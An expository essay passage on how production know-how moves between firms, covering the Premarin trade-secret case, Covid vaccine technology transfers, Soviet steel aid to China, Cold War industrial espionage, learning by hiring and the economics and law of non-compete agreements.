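Premarin, a hormone treatment for menopause symptoms, is a mixture of estrogens from the urine of pregnant mares, not a single small molecule or a protein. A plant in Brandon, Manitoba, extracts and purifies the estrogens. The American company Wyeth, now part of Pfizer, began selling Premarin in 1942. The Pharma Letter's *FDA Rejects Generic Premarin Challenge* (1997) says that the drug's patent expired in 1971, and Wyeth's last patent on a related extraction method expired in 1975. But Wyeth never patented the process it used. In 1997 Premarin was the most widely prescribed drug in the United States but still had no generic competitor.

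Other firms sold generic versions of the estrogen drug Premarin until 1991, as FDA's *Approvability of a Synthetic Generic Version of Premarin* (1997) recounts. This conflicts with the usual explanation that secrecy prevents copying. The Cancer Letter's *Premarin's 84-year hold on the market ends* (2026) credits trade secrets with helping the drug resist generics for all that time. When the generics were on sale, the official standard defined the drug by its two most abundant estrogens. In 1986 the FDA discovered that Premarin tablets released their hormones in an unusual pattern, so the copies might not act in the same way. It withdrew approval from all of them in 1991. The copies had met the old standard, but scientists had since learned that it was inadequate.

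Rivals then hoped to sell a synthetic version of Premarin. In 1997 the FDA refused to approve one because nobody had established which of the drug's components made it work. One minor estrogen made up less than 5% of the estrogens in the product, but in women who took the tablets, its metabolite reached about a third of the combined blood level of the two main estrogens' corresponding metabolites. A rival that copied only the two main estrogens would have missed it. Wyeth, Premarin's maker, had asked the FDA to reject any generic without this ingredient, so it benefited from the uncertainty about its own product.

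Even so, Wyeth could make Premarin very consistently. Across 500 batches of tablets, the shares of the two main estrogens typically varied by only 2 or 3%.

A small Minnesota company, Natural Biologics, tried to copy the natural version. Its founder, David Saveraid, was a former agricultural salesman with no background in chemistry. He started in 1991 with Wyeth's expired patents, scientific papers and official records of the Brandon plant's waste, but a process based on one of the patents could not be scaled up. In October 1994 he telephoned Douglas Irvine, a former Wyeth chemist and one of the firm's leading experts on Premarin, and by early 1996 he had called him more than 50 times, for over 1,000 minutes in total. Less than four months after the first call, Saveraid gave a university pilot plant a typed description of a quite different process. By the end of March 1995 the plant had been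 running it successfully for four weeks. *Inside Wyeth v. Natural Biologics* (2005), published by Wyeth's lawyers, Faegre & Benson, reprints the trial judge's findings.

The judge found that this process was essentially the same as Wyeth's and that Saveraid had obtained it improperly. The judge permanently barred Natural Biologics from using it, reasoning that nobody had legitimately replicated the process in decades. According to FindLaw's *Wyeth v. Natural Biologics, Inc*, the company argued on appeal that the ban should last only as long as an honest competitor would need to develop the process. The appeal court upheld the permanent ban in 2005.

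The case suggests that Wyeth's process was mostly secret rather than tacit. Three years with the public documents had not been enough, but an expert could explain the missing parts in a few months by telephone and fax. The university's staff already knew how to run a pilot plant, so nobody needed to teach them the ordinary skills.

A generic version of Premarin won approval in November 2025, fifty years after Wyeth's last related patent expired. HHS, the US health department, called it the first such approval in more than 30 years, which is consistent with the existence of earlier generics. Chain Drug Review's *Ingenus launches first FDA-approved generic for Premarin tablets* reports that the maker, Ingenus, launched it in all five strengths. By then copies were much easier to check, because FDA laboratories had developed a test that can identify 48 steroid compounds consistently present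 in the original. FDA's *Draft Guidance on Conjugated Estrogens* (2025), which covers the cream, recommends that a copy made from mares' urine contain all 48.

There is still little competition. Ingenus described its tablets as the only approved generic, and the market is less attractive than it was, because use of hormone treatment fell sharply in the early 2000s after a study linked it to health risks. In Canada, Pfizer has stopped selling both the tablets and the cream, although it will keep making the drug there for American patients. Pfizer cited "business reasons" for withdrawing the cream (Alberga, 2026, *Menopause drug made in Canada won't be available to Canadians*).

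### Learning in the laboratory and learning in the plant

Even a firm that knows exactly what it wants to make must develop a process for making it in quantity. Gary Pisano, a management scholar at Harvard, compared 23 such development projects in the 1990s, some for small-molecule drugs and others for biologics. He distinguished learning before doing, in which researchers solve production problems in the laboratory, from learning by doing, in which they solve them in the plant.

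In the small-molecule projects, firms that did more laboratory research before moving to the plant tended to finish sooner. Chemists had enough theory and experience to predict how a reaction would behave in a large tank. In the biotechnology projects, firms did better by moving to the plant early. Living cells often behaved differently at full scale, in ways nobody could yet predict.

Pisano's sample was small, and biotechnology was young at the time. Researchers can now better predict how cells will behave in a large tank, so the contrast is probably weaker today. But the contrast helps explain why followers find biologics harder to copy. A generic maker can do much of its learning cheaply at the bench, using published chemistry, while a biosimilar maker needs time in a suitable plant, where each failed batch is expensive.

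### How fast can a willing teacher pass on a process?

The Covid-19 pandemic gave vaccine developers a strong reason to teach other manufacturers quickly. They shared documents, sent staff and helped to find equipment and materials. The time such a transfer takes is a rough lower limit on how long a follower would need to reproduce the same process without help. Generic makers usually don't have to reproduce the owner's process, so the limit usually doesn't apply to them.

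The table shows approximate times for four transfers.

| Vaccine | Receiving manufacturer | Agreement | Output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech–Pfizer | Former Novartis plant in Marburg, Germany | September 2020 | European regulator approved the plant in March 2021 | 6 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Serum Institute, India | June 2020 | At least 40 million doses in stock by the end of December 2020 | 7 |
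| Moderna | Lonza, Switzerland | May 2020 | Commercial production by about January 2021 | 8 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Emergent BioSolutions, United States | April 2020 | FDA cleared the first batches in June 2021 | 14 |

The three fastest transfers took six to eight months, whereas manufacturers often allow a year or two in normal times. Conditions were unusually favourable. Governments paid for much of the work before anyone knew whether the vaccines would succeed, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. The receiving companies also had experience to draw on. BioNTech bought the Marburg plant together with its roughly 300 experienced employees. The Serum Institute was already the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, and had begun preparing before it signed the agreement.

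Emergent's trouble shows that a manufacturer can fail even when others are willing to teach it. The company had been given the processes it needed, but it lacked the discipline to run two of them safely side by side. Its Baltimore plant was making ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, and in early 2021 material from one contaminated a batch of the other, spoiling up to 15 million doses. The FDA then found poor hygiene and training at the plant, and tens of millions more doses went to waste.

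Six months is therefore a reasonable lower limit on the time needed to move a new biological process into an experienced plant. As Teece's work on the cost of transfer would suggest, documents alone are not enough to transfer the process. Engineers also have to adapt it to different equipment, train the operators, and make several successful batches in a row to convince the regulator.

### Afrigen's attempt without the originators

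In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) chose a group of South African institutions to develop a Covid vaccine and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would develop the process. Like Moderna's and BioNTech's vaccines, this one would use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make a viral protein. The WHO asked Moderna and BioNTech to share their know-how, but neither agreed.

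Afrigen based its vaccine on Moderna's. Scientists at Stanford University had already published the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine, and Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic. By early February 2022, a little over seven months after the WHO's announcement, Afrigen had made its first laboratory batches with help from South African universities and foreign scientists.

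Afrigen's first-copy lag of seven months was about as long as the Serum Institute's with AstraZeneca's help, but Afrigen was still far from competitive production. The Serum Institute had tens of millions of doses, while Afrigen had a tiny amount of material for tests. Afrigen hoped to begin human trials before the end of 2022, but the schedule slipped, and the programme had no licensed vaccine by the end of 2025.

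Lack of know-how was only one reason. Afrigen had to build and equip a facility that met the standards for human medicines, and it had far less money than the vaccine companies. Demand for Covid vaccines also collapsed soon after Afrigen's first success, so finishing its vaccine became less urgent. The programme turned to other diseases, such as tuberculosis, and passed its methods on to about 15 partner manufacturers. The WHO and its partner, the Medicines Patent Pool, planned a second phase for 2026 to 2030 to turn those methods into products the manufacturers can sell.

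### Would it help to disclose more?

A patent is meant to give an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for explaining the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. In *Knowledge transfer for large-scale vaccine manufacturing* (2020), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Arti Rai and Timo Minssen argued that this exchange works poorly for vaccines and other biologics, because companies often file patents before they have worked out how to manufacture at scale and can keep what they learn afterwards as trade secrets. They therefore recommended that governments that pay for vaccine development use their influence to make companies share manufacturing know-how, including by training other firms. Feldman's *Trade Secrets in Biologic Medicine* (2022) describes the same conflict between the openness that patents require and the secrecy that companies want.

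Drug companies raised three main objections when India and South Africa proposed suspending intellectual property rights on Covid products. They said the real shortage was of factories, materials and trained people. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, pointed out in May 2021 that its vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries, and warned that inexperienced manufacturers would compete for scarce supplies. Companies also said hurried newcomers might make unsafe vaccines, and that firms would invest less in the next emergency if governments gave away the firms' know-how.

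The shortage of capacity was real, but it does not refute Price and colleagues' argument, because turning an ordinary plant into a vaccine plant requires know-how. The Marburg factory had not made mRNA vaccines before BioNTech bought it. Moderna's patent promise also supports their argument, since it did not lead to a rush of copies. Emergent's record supports the industry's concern about quality, although Emergent was an American contractor chosen by the companies and the US government.

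The argument about incentives is harder to test. It seems weaker for Moderna than for a company that risks its own money, because the US government paid for much of the vaccine's development. Compulsory sharing is also hard to enforce. A government can order a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily tell whether the company's engineers are teaching well. Reluctant engineers could answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, as some of Collins's laser builders did.

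## Does know-how travel in people, documents or machines?

A firm that passes on a process usually sends documents, machines and teachers together, as the vaccine companies did, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The most informative cases are those where a follower received only some of these.

### Steel plants with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects. The twenty that made steel contained 304 plants, modelled on 14 Soviet ones. Each plant was supposed to receive the latest Soviet machinery and blueprints, along with experts who would stay for about three years to train its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Deliveries ran late, so the plants started work with old Chinese equipment. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped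 sending machines. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the plants for 40 years. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, productivity and workforces, and chance seems to have largely decided what each plant got. For example, plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The experts arrived late, partly because their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese, and by the time they had to go home they had trained workers only at Baotou. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had received its furnace but no training, workers were "copying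 Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made.

Machines alone helped for a while. After seven years, plants that had received only machines were producing 12% more steel than plants that had received nothing, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. The benefit of adding training grew over time. Plants with machines and training produced 8% more than plants with machines alone after two years, 19% more after 20 years and 49% more after 40, which is equivalent to growing about 1% a year faster for four decades. They did this without using significantly more workers, coke or iron.

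Some of the early gain came from simple improvements. The experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time to analyse molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. They also taught engineers to maintain machines before they broke down. The gains continued after the experts left. The trained plants were more likely to adopt a new steelmaking process that spread in the 1960s, and to replace their Soviet equipment when it became obsolete, at a time when China could buy little from abroad. Some of the training had encouraged plants to set up their own research laboratories. The experts had taught the plants how to make steel and had also helped them develop what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

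No plant received training without machines, so the study cannot show what the experts would have achieved by teaching alone. Some of what they taught was not tacit, since the engineers' course included mathematics, physics and chemistry, which are in textbooks. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school, so part of what the experts supplied was an ordinary technical education. A follower whose engineers already had that education would probably gain less from the same visit.

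### What stolen documents are worth

East Germany is nearly the opposite case, because it received information without the people who had produced it. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran informants in West German companies, many of them mid-level engineers. They stayed in the West and sent back what they learned. A database of these deliveries survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the analysis covered 151,627 pieces of information and 16 sectors between 1970 and 1989.

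They estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity was 40% of the West German level, it would have been about 35% without the spying. That is a respectable result for a department with about 260 full-time staff, but most of the gap remained.

The Stasi might have targeted industries that were going to improve anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson, in a 2017 working paper of the same title, looked only at information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, before anyone could have known which industries would do well. They found a somewhat larger effect. They also found that East German spying had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if the spying itself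 was responsible.

Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level benefited most. This fits Gilli and Gilli's view that stolen data helps most when a follower has only a few problems left to solve.

Spying also seems to have displaced research, since industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. Meyersson, quoted by the news site OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the whole programme a failure, because the secrecy that spying required was bad for science and the money came at the expense of East Germany's own innovation. She pointed to early successes, such as reverse engineering an IBM mainframe computer, but thought the programme stalled when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. The two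 views can be reconciled, because stolen information could have raised productivity across 16 sectors while doing little for the hardest technology in one of them.

The Soviet Union ran a larger programme for its weapons industry. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a report from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense that Cheung and colleagues attribute to the CIA, estimated that Western technology could shorten the Soviet development cycle by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for those at an earlier stage. Earlier projects probably gained more because their designers could still avoid most of the mistakes. In one of the most successful cases, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years.

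These figures are upper limits. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s, but the report gives the number in which it eliminated or shortened a phase of the work only as more than a thousand. Far more projects used it to make what they were building more advanced. The report also found that the time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon had stayed "about the same". Soviet designers apparently used much of the help to build better weapons instead of finishing sooner, so theft can narrow the gap with the frontier even if development times don't fall.

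The estimates came from Soviet assessments of the programme, and Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings to make themselves look important. The American officials who published the estimates maintained that the figures for money saved were conservative, but they wanted tighter export controls, so they had little reason to correct for exaggeration.

The Soviet Union stole machines as well as documents. It used about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment it acquired each year, compared with a fifth of the 100,000 documents. The lower share doesn't mean documents were worth less, since they are easy to collect in bulk and a fifth of them is still 20,000. But American officials thought equipment was of more immediate value to Soviet engineers, who could copy the design ideas built into it. They thought the Soviet weakness was in engineering rather than basic science, and particularly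 in turning an advanced device into something a factory could produce in quantity.

Modern espionage is better documented from the victim's side. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) compiles 164 publicly disclosed incidents involving American firms, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of cases. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years, while failed attempts had no such effect. But these losses are a poor measure of how much know-how the thieves absorbed. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of world exports in the affected industries, and some of the stolen secrets had nothing to do with production. In one case, a manager at an American sprinkler company's Chinese plant gave a competitor the company's pricing strategy.

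### What a new employee brings

Hiring is supposed to solve the problem with documents, because the person hired has already used the knowledge. Economists usually study this through patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on and so provide a partial record of where ideas went.

In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut examined citations to important semiconductor patents. They found that knowledge tended to stay local only in some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, and that engineers who changed firms but stayed in the region helped to spread it there. Anyone could read the patents, so publication alone evidently did not put distant firms on an equal footing.

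But hiring an engineer doesn't always teach a firm something new. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied engineers who had left American firms for foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to learn from them if it was less tied to its own past technology, if their expertise was far from what it already knew, and if they worked outside its core business. A firm with well-established methods may use a recruit simply as an extra worker.

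This seems to contradict Cohen and Levinthal, who thought that a recruit's colleagues have to know enough to understand the recruit. The difference is probably one of degree. Firms that hire patenting engineers usually have enough technical knowledge to understand a specialist from another part of the field, and they have little to learn from someone who knows what they already know. Patents also leave out most production know-how, so the result does not show that a firm can start making an unfamiliar product by hiring an expert in it.

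Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov measured production more directly in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), using records of workers who moved between Danish manufacturers. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, and the gain lasted for several years. It was larger when the recruits were more educated or skilled. The average firm's productivity gain was about 0.35% a year. This is small, but it reflects routine hiring of all kinds of workers, few of whom were probably hired to bring over a particular process. Some of the gain may not come from learning, because a firm that is already improving may find it easier to attract good people.

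There is similar evidence for AI workers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that firms more central to the movement of these workers had slightly higher market values the following year, after allowing for workforce size. However, market value is a very indirect measure of know-how.

The strongest evidence against relying on a single recruit comes from Wall Street. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied star analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares. Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and on average the decline lasted at least five years, even though an analyst's work needs no factory and so seems highly portable. The decline was most severe for those who moved without their colleagues or joined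 a weaker firm. Those who joined a stronger firm had no significant decline.

Some of what looked like individual skill therefore depended on the old firm's other analysts, information and ways of working. The performance measure was a ranking based on investors' votes, so part of the decline may reflect lost visibility. The findings are compatible with the Danish ones, because a recruit can perform worse than before and still teach the new employer a great deal.

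### One person, a team, or the tools

Whether one person is enough depends largely on whether most of the losses come from one gap in knowledge or from many. Suppose a factory's process has ten independent faults, each of which ruins 5% of its output, so only 60% of what it makes is good. A recruit who can fix one fault raises the yield to 63%, while a team that can fix all ten raises it to 100%. If instead one fault ruins 90% of the output and the other nine ruin 1% each, the yield is about 9%, and a recruit who can fix the biggest fault raises it to 91%.

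Sometimes one person can supply the missing know-how. A TEA laser could fail because one electrical lead was too long, and one former Wyeth chemist was enough to transfer the know-how for making Premarin. A leading-edge chip process requires more know-how than one person is likely to have, which may be why Liang Mong-song took a team to SMIC. Even a team can know too little. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos didn't know everything Britain needed to build a bomb.

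A team that can teach doesn't have to stay permanently. The Soviet steel experts were in China for about three years, and the plants where they trained staff were still pulling ahead decades later. Such teaching requires the consent of whoever owns the know-how, or at least a large group of former employees with time to teach, and it needs equipment for the pupils to practise on.

Experts and documents are of little use if the follower lacks an essential tool and cannot make it, as with the mirrors for the EUV prototype in Shenzhen. In 1985, American officials foresaw a similar difficulty for Soviet chipmakers. The Soviet Union had copied an Intel processor so closely that it even imitated the part number, but to copy more complex chips, its engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and master the manufacturing steps. They would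 also need more advanced Western equipment.

A missing tool is a lasting obstacle only if the follower cannot learn to build one. The Chinese steel plants that had received training began adopting modern casting furnaces 10 to 20 years after the Soviet transfer, despite a Western embargo. Lithography machines have taken longer, because the mirrors, light sources and other components each depend on production know-how held by a different set of firms.

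## Do non-compete laws slow the leak?

A firm that cannot keep its know-how secret can try to keep the employees who have it. One way is a non-compete, a contract term that bars employees from working for a rival for a time after they leave. Non-competes make skilled people change employers less often. Their effect on how quickly rivals acquire a capability is much less clear, because hardly anyone has measured it.

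### What the law can forbid

Non-competes are common among engineers. In a survey of 1,029 members of an American engineering institute, 43% had signed one in the previous ten years (Marx 2018, *Reforming Non-Competes to Support Workers*). Most of these agreements lasted no more than a year, but over a third were longer. Employers usually also make staff promise not to disclose confidential information. That promise is hard to enforce because a firm can rarely find out what a former employee tells new colleagues. It can easily find out where that person works, so breaches of a non-compete are easier to detect.

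Most American states enforce a non-compete if its length, area and scope are reasonable. Few disputes reach a judgment. Courts published only 1,017 non-compete decisions in 2009, when the country had about 154 million workers. But many people comply without being sued. Marx interviewed 52 people in the speech recognition industry. Some had left the field for a while because of a non-compete, though none of their former employers had sued them. People also sign non-competes about as often in states whose courts won't enforce them as in states whose courts will, so some may be obeying a term with no legal force.

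Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee is paid but may not yet work for anyone else. Having to pay the salary discourages firms from imposing it on people who know nothing important. Employees find it easier to accept than a year without pay, so courts tend to view it more favorably.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids people to take or misuse the information, but normally leaves them free to join a rival. It also allows the rival to discover the same information independently or by reverse engineering. Trade secret law protects codified knowledge better than tacit knowledge. A court can order an engineer to return a file, but the engineer will still know how to tell that a batch is about to fail. The owner also has to tell the court what the secret is, which is impossible for what Collins called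 unrecognised knowledge.

Some American courts have gone further and accepted that a new job can make disclosure of trade secrets inevitable, even if the employee means to keep quiet. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a PepsiCo manager who knew the firm's plans for sports drinks accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. The courts kept him from starting the job for about five months. The doctrine lets trade secret law work much like a non-compete, even when the employee never signed one, and California's courts reject it. Taiwan's courts similarly barred the chip engineer Liang Mong-song from working for Samsung years after his non-compete with TSMC had expired, though the final ruling came too late to delay Samsung's 14-nanometre chips.

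### When the state forbids it

Governments have sometimes tried to stop skilled people from leaving, as Britain did in the eighteenth century when it banned artisans from emigrating. Samuel Slater, who knew the Arkwright cotton-spinning machine, got past the emigration officers in 1789 disguised as a farm boy and set up the first American mill to spin cotton by machine. Marx thinks American industrialisation would surely have come later if the ban had stopped him. That is plausible, though Britain had many other artisans who could have made the same journey.

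The modern equivalents mostly punish people for transferring technology rather than for changing jobs. South Korea's government keeps a list of national core technologies, including advanced memory chips, and anyone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Taiwan created a similar offence in 2022, with a sentence of five to twelve years. It also requires some people who work on government-funded core technology to get permission before travelling to China. Taiwanese prosecutors first brought charges under the offence in August 2025, against three people accused of taking secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

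Criminal penalties probably deter some people whom a lawsuit would not, particularly if a foreign employer has promised to pay their legal costs. But prosecutors usually need evidence that somebody took something, and a careful employee may leave little. South Korean prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that one Samsung engineer had copied hundreds of steps of a memory-chip process by hand before leaving for a Chinese rival. National laws are also hard to enforce against people who have already moved abroad, such as the former ASML engineers on China's EUV project.

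### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s the United States had two main centres of electronics and computing: Silicon Valley in California, and the towns along Route 128 outside Boston. By the end of the 1980s Silicon Valley was far ahead. AnnaLee Saxenian, a political scientist, argued in *Regional Advantage* (1994) that the difference was cultural. Engineers in Silicon Valley moved from firm to firm and took what they knew with them, while Route 128's firms made most things in-house and expected people to stay for their whole careers. According to Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*, Saxenian found that early lawsuits against departing employees in Silicon Valley were slow or inconclusive, so most firms learned to live with high turnover. Data General, a leading Route 128 firm, "repeatedly sued competitors and former employees".

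Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted most of this story but thought the law came before the culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not. California's rule dated from the 1870s, when the new state was assembling a legal code out of Spanish, Mexican and English law, so nobody had designed it to help technology firms.

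Gilson argued that California's rule against non-competes still helped the firms there, because it solved a problem they could not have solved themselves. Every firm gains from hiring its rivals' engineers but would prefer to keep its own. If non-competes are available, each firm has a reason to use them, even if all of them would be better off in a region where nobody did. Because California's rule removed that option, each firm lost some of its secrets to its neighbours and learned some of theirs, and Gilson thought the gains were larger than the losses. He did not think this would be true everywhere, and warned other states against simply copying the rule.

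Comparing the two regions cannot show which explanation is right, because they differed in many other ways. Route 128 specialised in minicomputers, which personal computers then displaced. California's firms could still sue over trade secrets, or retain employees with shares they would forfeit by leaving. Boston also recovered and became a leading centre for biotechnology while Massachusetts still enforced non-competes.

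In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used monthly data from a government household survey to track college-educated men who worked in computing in the 20 largest metropolitan areas with a computer industry. In Silicon Valley these men changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which favours a statewide cause such as the law over a local culture. But in other industries Californians changed jobs no more often than anyone else, even though the law covered them too. Perhaps non-competes matter most where employees know something worth protecting. Fallick and colleagues said they had no direct evidence that the law was responsible.

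### Michigan's accident

A better test is to see what happens when one place changes its law. Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban by mistake in March 1985, when it passed a general reform of antitrust law that also repealed other old statutes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes. One Michigan lawyer recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language", and that lawyers suddenly noticed the ban had gone.

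Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who were active before the change in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different firms. They compared the change in the rate of moves in Michigan with the change in the other ten states, so that a national boom or recession would not distort the result. They also allowed for the ups and downs of the car industry.

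They first estimated that the change made Michigan's inventors 19.8% less likely to move, but the figure they published in 2009 was 8.1%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Moves in Michigan still rose, but more slowly than elsewhere until the late 1990s, when they jumped. The same lawyer said that by then judges had grown tired of non-competes and were enforcing them less strictly. The change affected inventors with narrow specialities more than others, as one would expect, because most firms that want to hire them are competitors.

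Patents are an imperfect record of careers because they do not show when an inventor moved or whether the inventor was fired. They also omit people who never patent anything, including many of those who keep a production line running.

The change in Michigan's law discouraged inventors from moving within the state, but *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that it also drove some to states that did not enforce non-competes. This effect was stronger for inventors whose work was more influential. Non-competes can therefore keep know-how from nearby firms while sending it to firms in states such as California.

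There is less evidence of the predicted damage to new firms. Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, studied the same accident and found no fall in the rate at which new businesses opened in Michigan. New businesses created more jobs in some comparisons, but not when Carlino compared Michigan with a weighted mix of states chosen to match its earlier history.

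### Hawaii's ban

Hawaii deliberately changed its law in the opposite direction, banning non-competes in new contracts at technology businesses, in practice software firms, from July 2015. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states. The ban raised the rate at which technology workers left their employers by about 11% and the pay of new recruits by about 4%. Average pay rose by less than 1%, presumably because most existing staff were still on their old contracts.

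Hawaii is small and remote, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also used employment records from 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement of non-competes, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs than similar workers who started in a state with no enforcement, and had earned 4.6% less in total. This comparison is weaker than the Hawaii one because the states differ in other ways, but the two results agree.

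### From fewer moves to slower rivals

These studies measured job changes, pay, new businesses and patents, not when a rival learned to make something. Estimating from that evidence how long non-compete laws delay a rival takes several more steps.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 engineers at a leading firm know how to make a certain alloy, and each has a 10% chance a year of leaving for the same rival. If the rival needs only one of them, it will wait six months on average. If the departure rate fell by 8.1%, as in Michigan, the wait would grow by about two weeks. If the rival needs ten of the 20, it will wait 6.7 years on average, and the same reduction would add about seven months. A one-year non-compete that everybody obeyed would add a year in both cases. So the law could matter a great deal for know-how that only a team can carry, but hardly at all for a trick that one person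 can explain, unless firms can make departing engineers wait before joining a rival.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, come closest to measuring the flow of knowledge. They scored how easily firms could enforce non-competes in every state from 1991 to 2014, and tracked what followed each state's first change. A typical increase in enforceability reduced the number of patents in the state, weighted by citations, by 16–18%, and the effect grew over at least ten years. The effect was twice as large for patents that cited another American firm's work as for those that did not, as one would expect if know-how had stopped moving between firms. But a firm that patents less has not necessarily fallen behind in production.

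Kate Reinmuth and Emma Rockall, writing in ProMarket, report a much larger effect on mobility than the Michigan study does. They estimate that the number of inventors changing employers fell by 31% within five years of stricter enforcement, and by 64% at firms backed by venture capital. If the 64% figure is right, non-competes restrict mobility in young industries more than the Michigan study suggests.

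### The case for non-competes

The main argument for non-competes is that firms will not pay to develop knowledge that employees can take to a rival. Suppose a firm spends a year teaching an engineer a difficult process. A rival that spent nothing on the training can then afford to offer a higher salary. If the firm expects this, it may train fewer people, do less research, or tell each employee only a small part of the process. A ban on non-competes could therefore make it easier for employees to leave but also reduce how much they know when they do.

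Johnson and colleagues found that firms invested more in research when non-competes were easier to enforce. But the same firms produced fewer patents, so the gains from the extra spending were smaller than the losses from other effects. Part of the loss may be because non-competes that stop rivals from hiring a firm's employees also stop the firm from hiring theirs. The Michigan lawyer said that employers there had liked the protection until they noticed that it also limited their own hiring.

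If non-competes led firms to train people better, some of the benefit should show up in wages. But in Hawaii, wages rose when non-competes ended. In other studies, doctors and chief executives with non-competes seem to earn more than those without, perhaps because they can bargain over the terms. Engineers seldom bargain, and about 70% of those in Marx's survey who had signed a non-compete first heard of it after receiving their job offer.

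A leading firm that cares only about its head start may accept fewer patents across the industry. The evidence on innovation gives governments a reason to dislike non-competes, but it does not show that non-competes fail to protect the firms that use them.

### The law at the end of 2026

The United States came close to a national ban. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule against almost all non-competes, including most of the 30 million or so already in force. A federal court in Texas struck it down that August, holding that the FTC "lacks substantive rulemaking authority" over unfair methods of competition, according to Foley & Lardner's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule*. After a change of president, the commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop their appeals, according to Morgan Lewis'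 *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026.

The FTC can still challenge individual employers. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the agency's chairman agreed that non-competes "can be pernicious" and promised to take offenders to court, giving a pet funeral company as his first example.

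This leaves the matter to the states, which are moving in opposite directions.

| Place | Non-competes for skilled employees |
|---|---|
| California | Void, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business |
| Washington State | Void from 30 June 2027, including existing ones |
| Massachusetts | Up to one year, in return for pay or another agreed benefit |
| Florida | Up to four years for people paid more than twice their county's average wage |
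| Britain | Enforceable if reasonable, with no fixed limit |
| China | Up to two years, with monthly compensation |

California has tightened its ban, and since 2024 its law has declared non-competes void wherever the employee signed them, although courts elsewhere need not agree. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also have general bans, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026).

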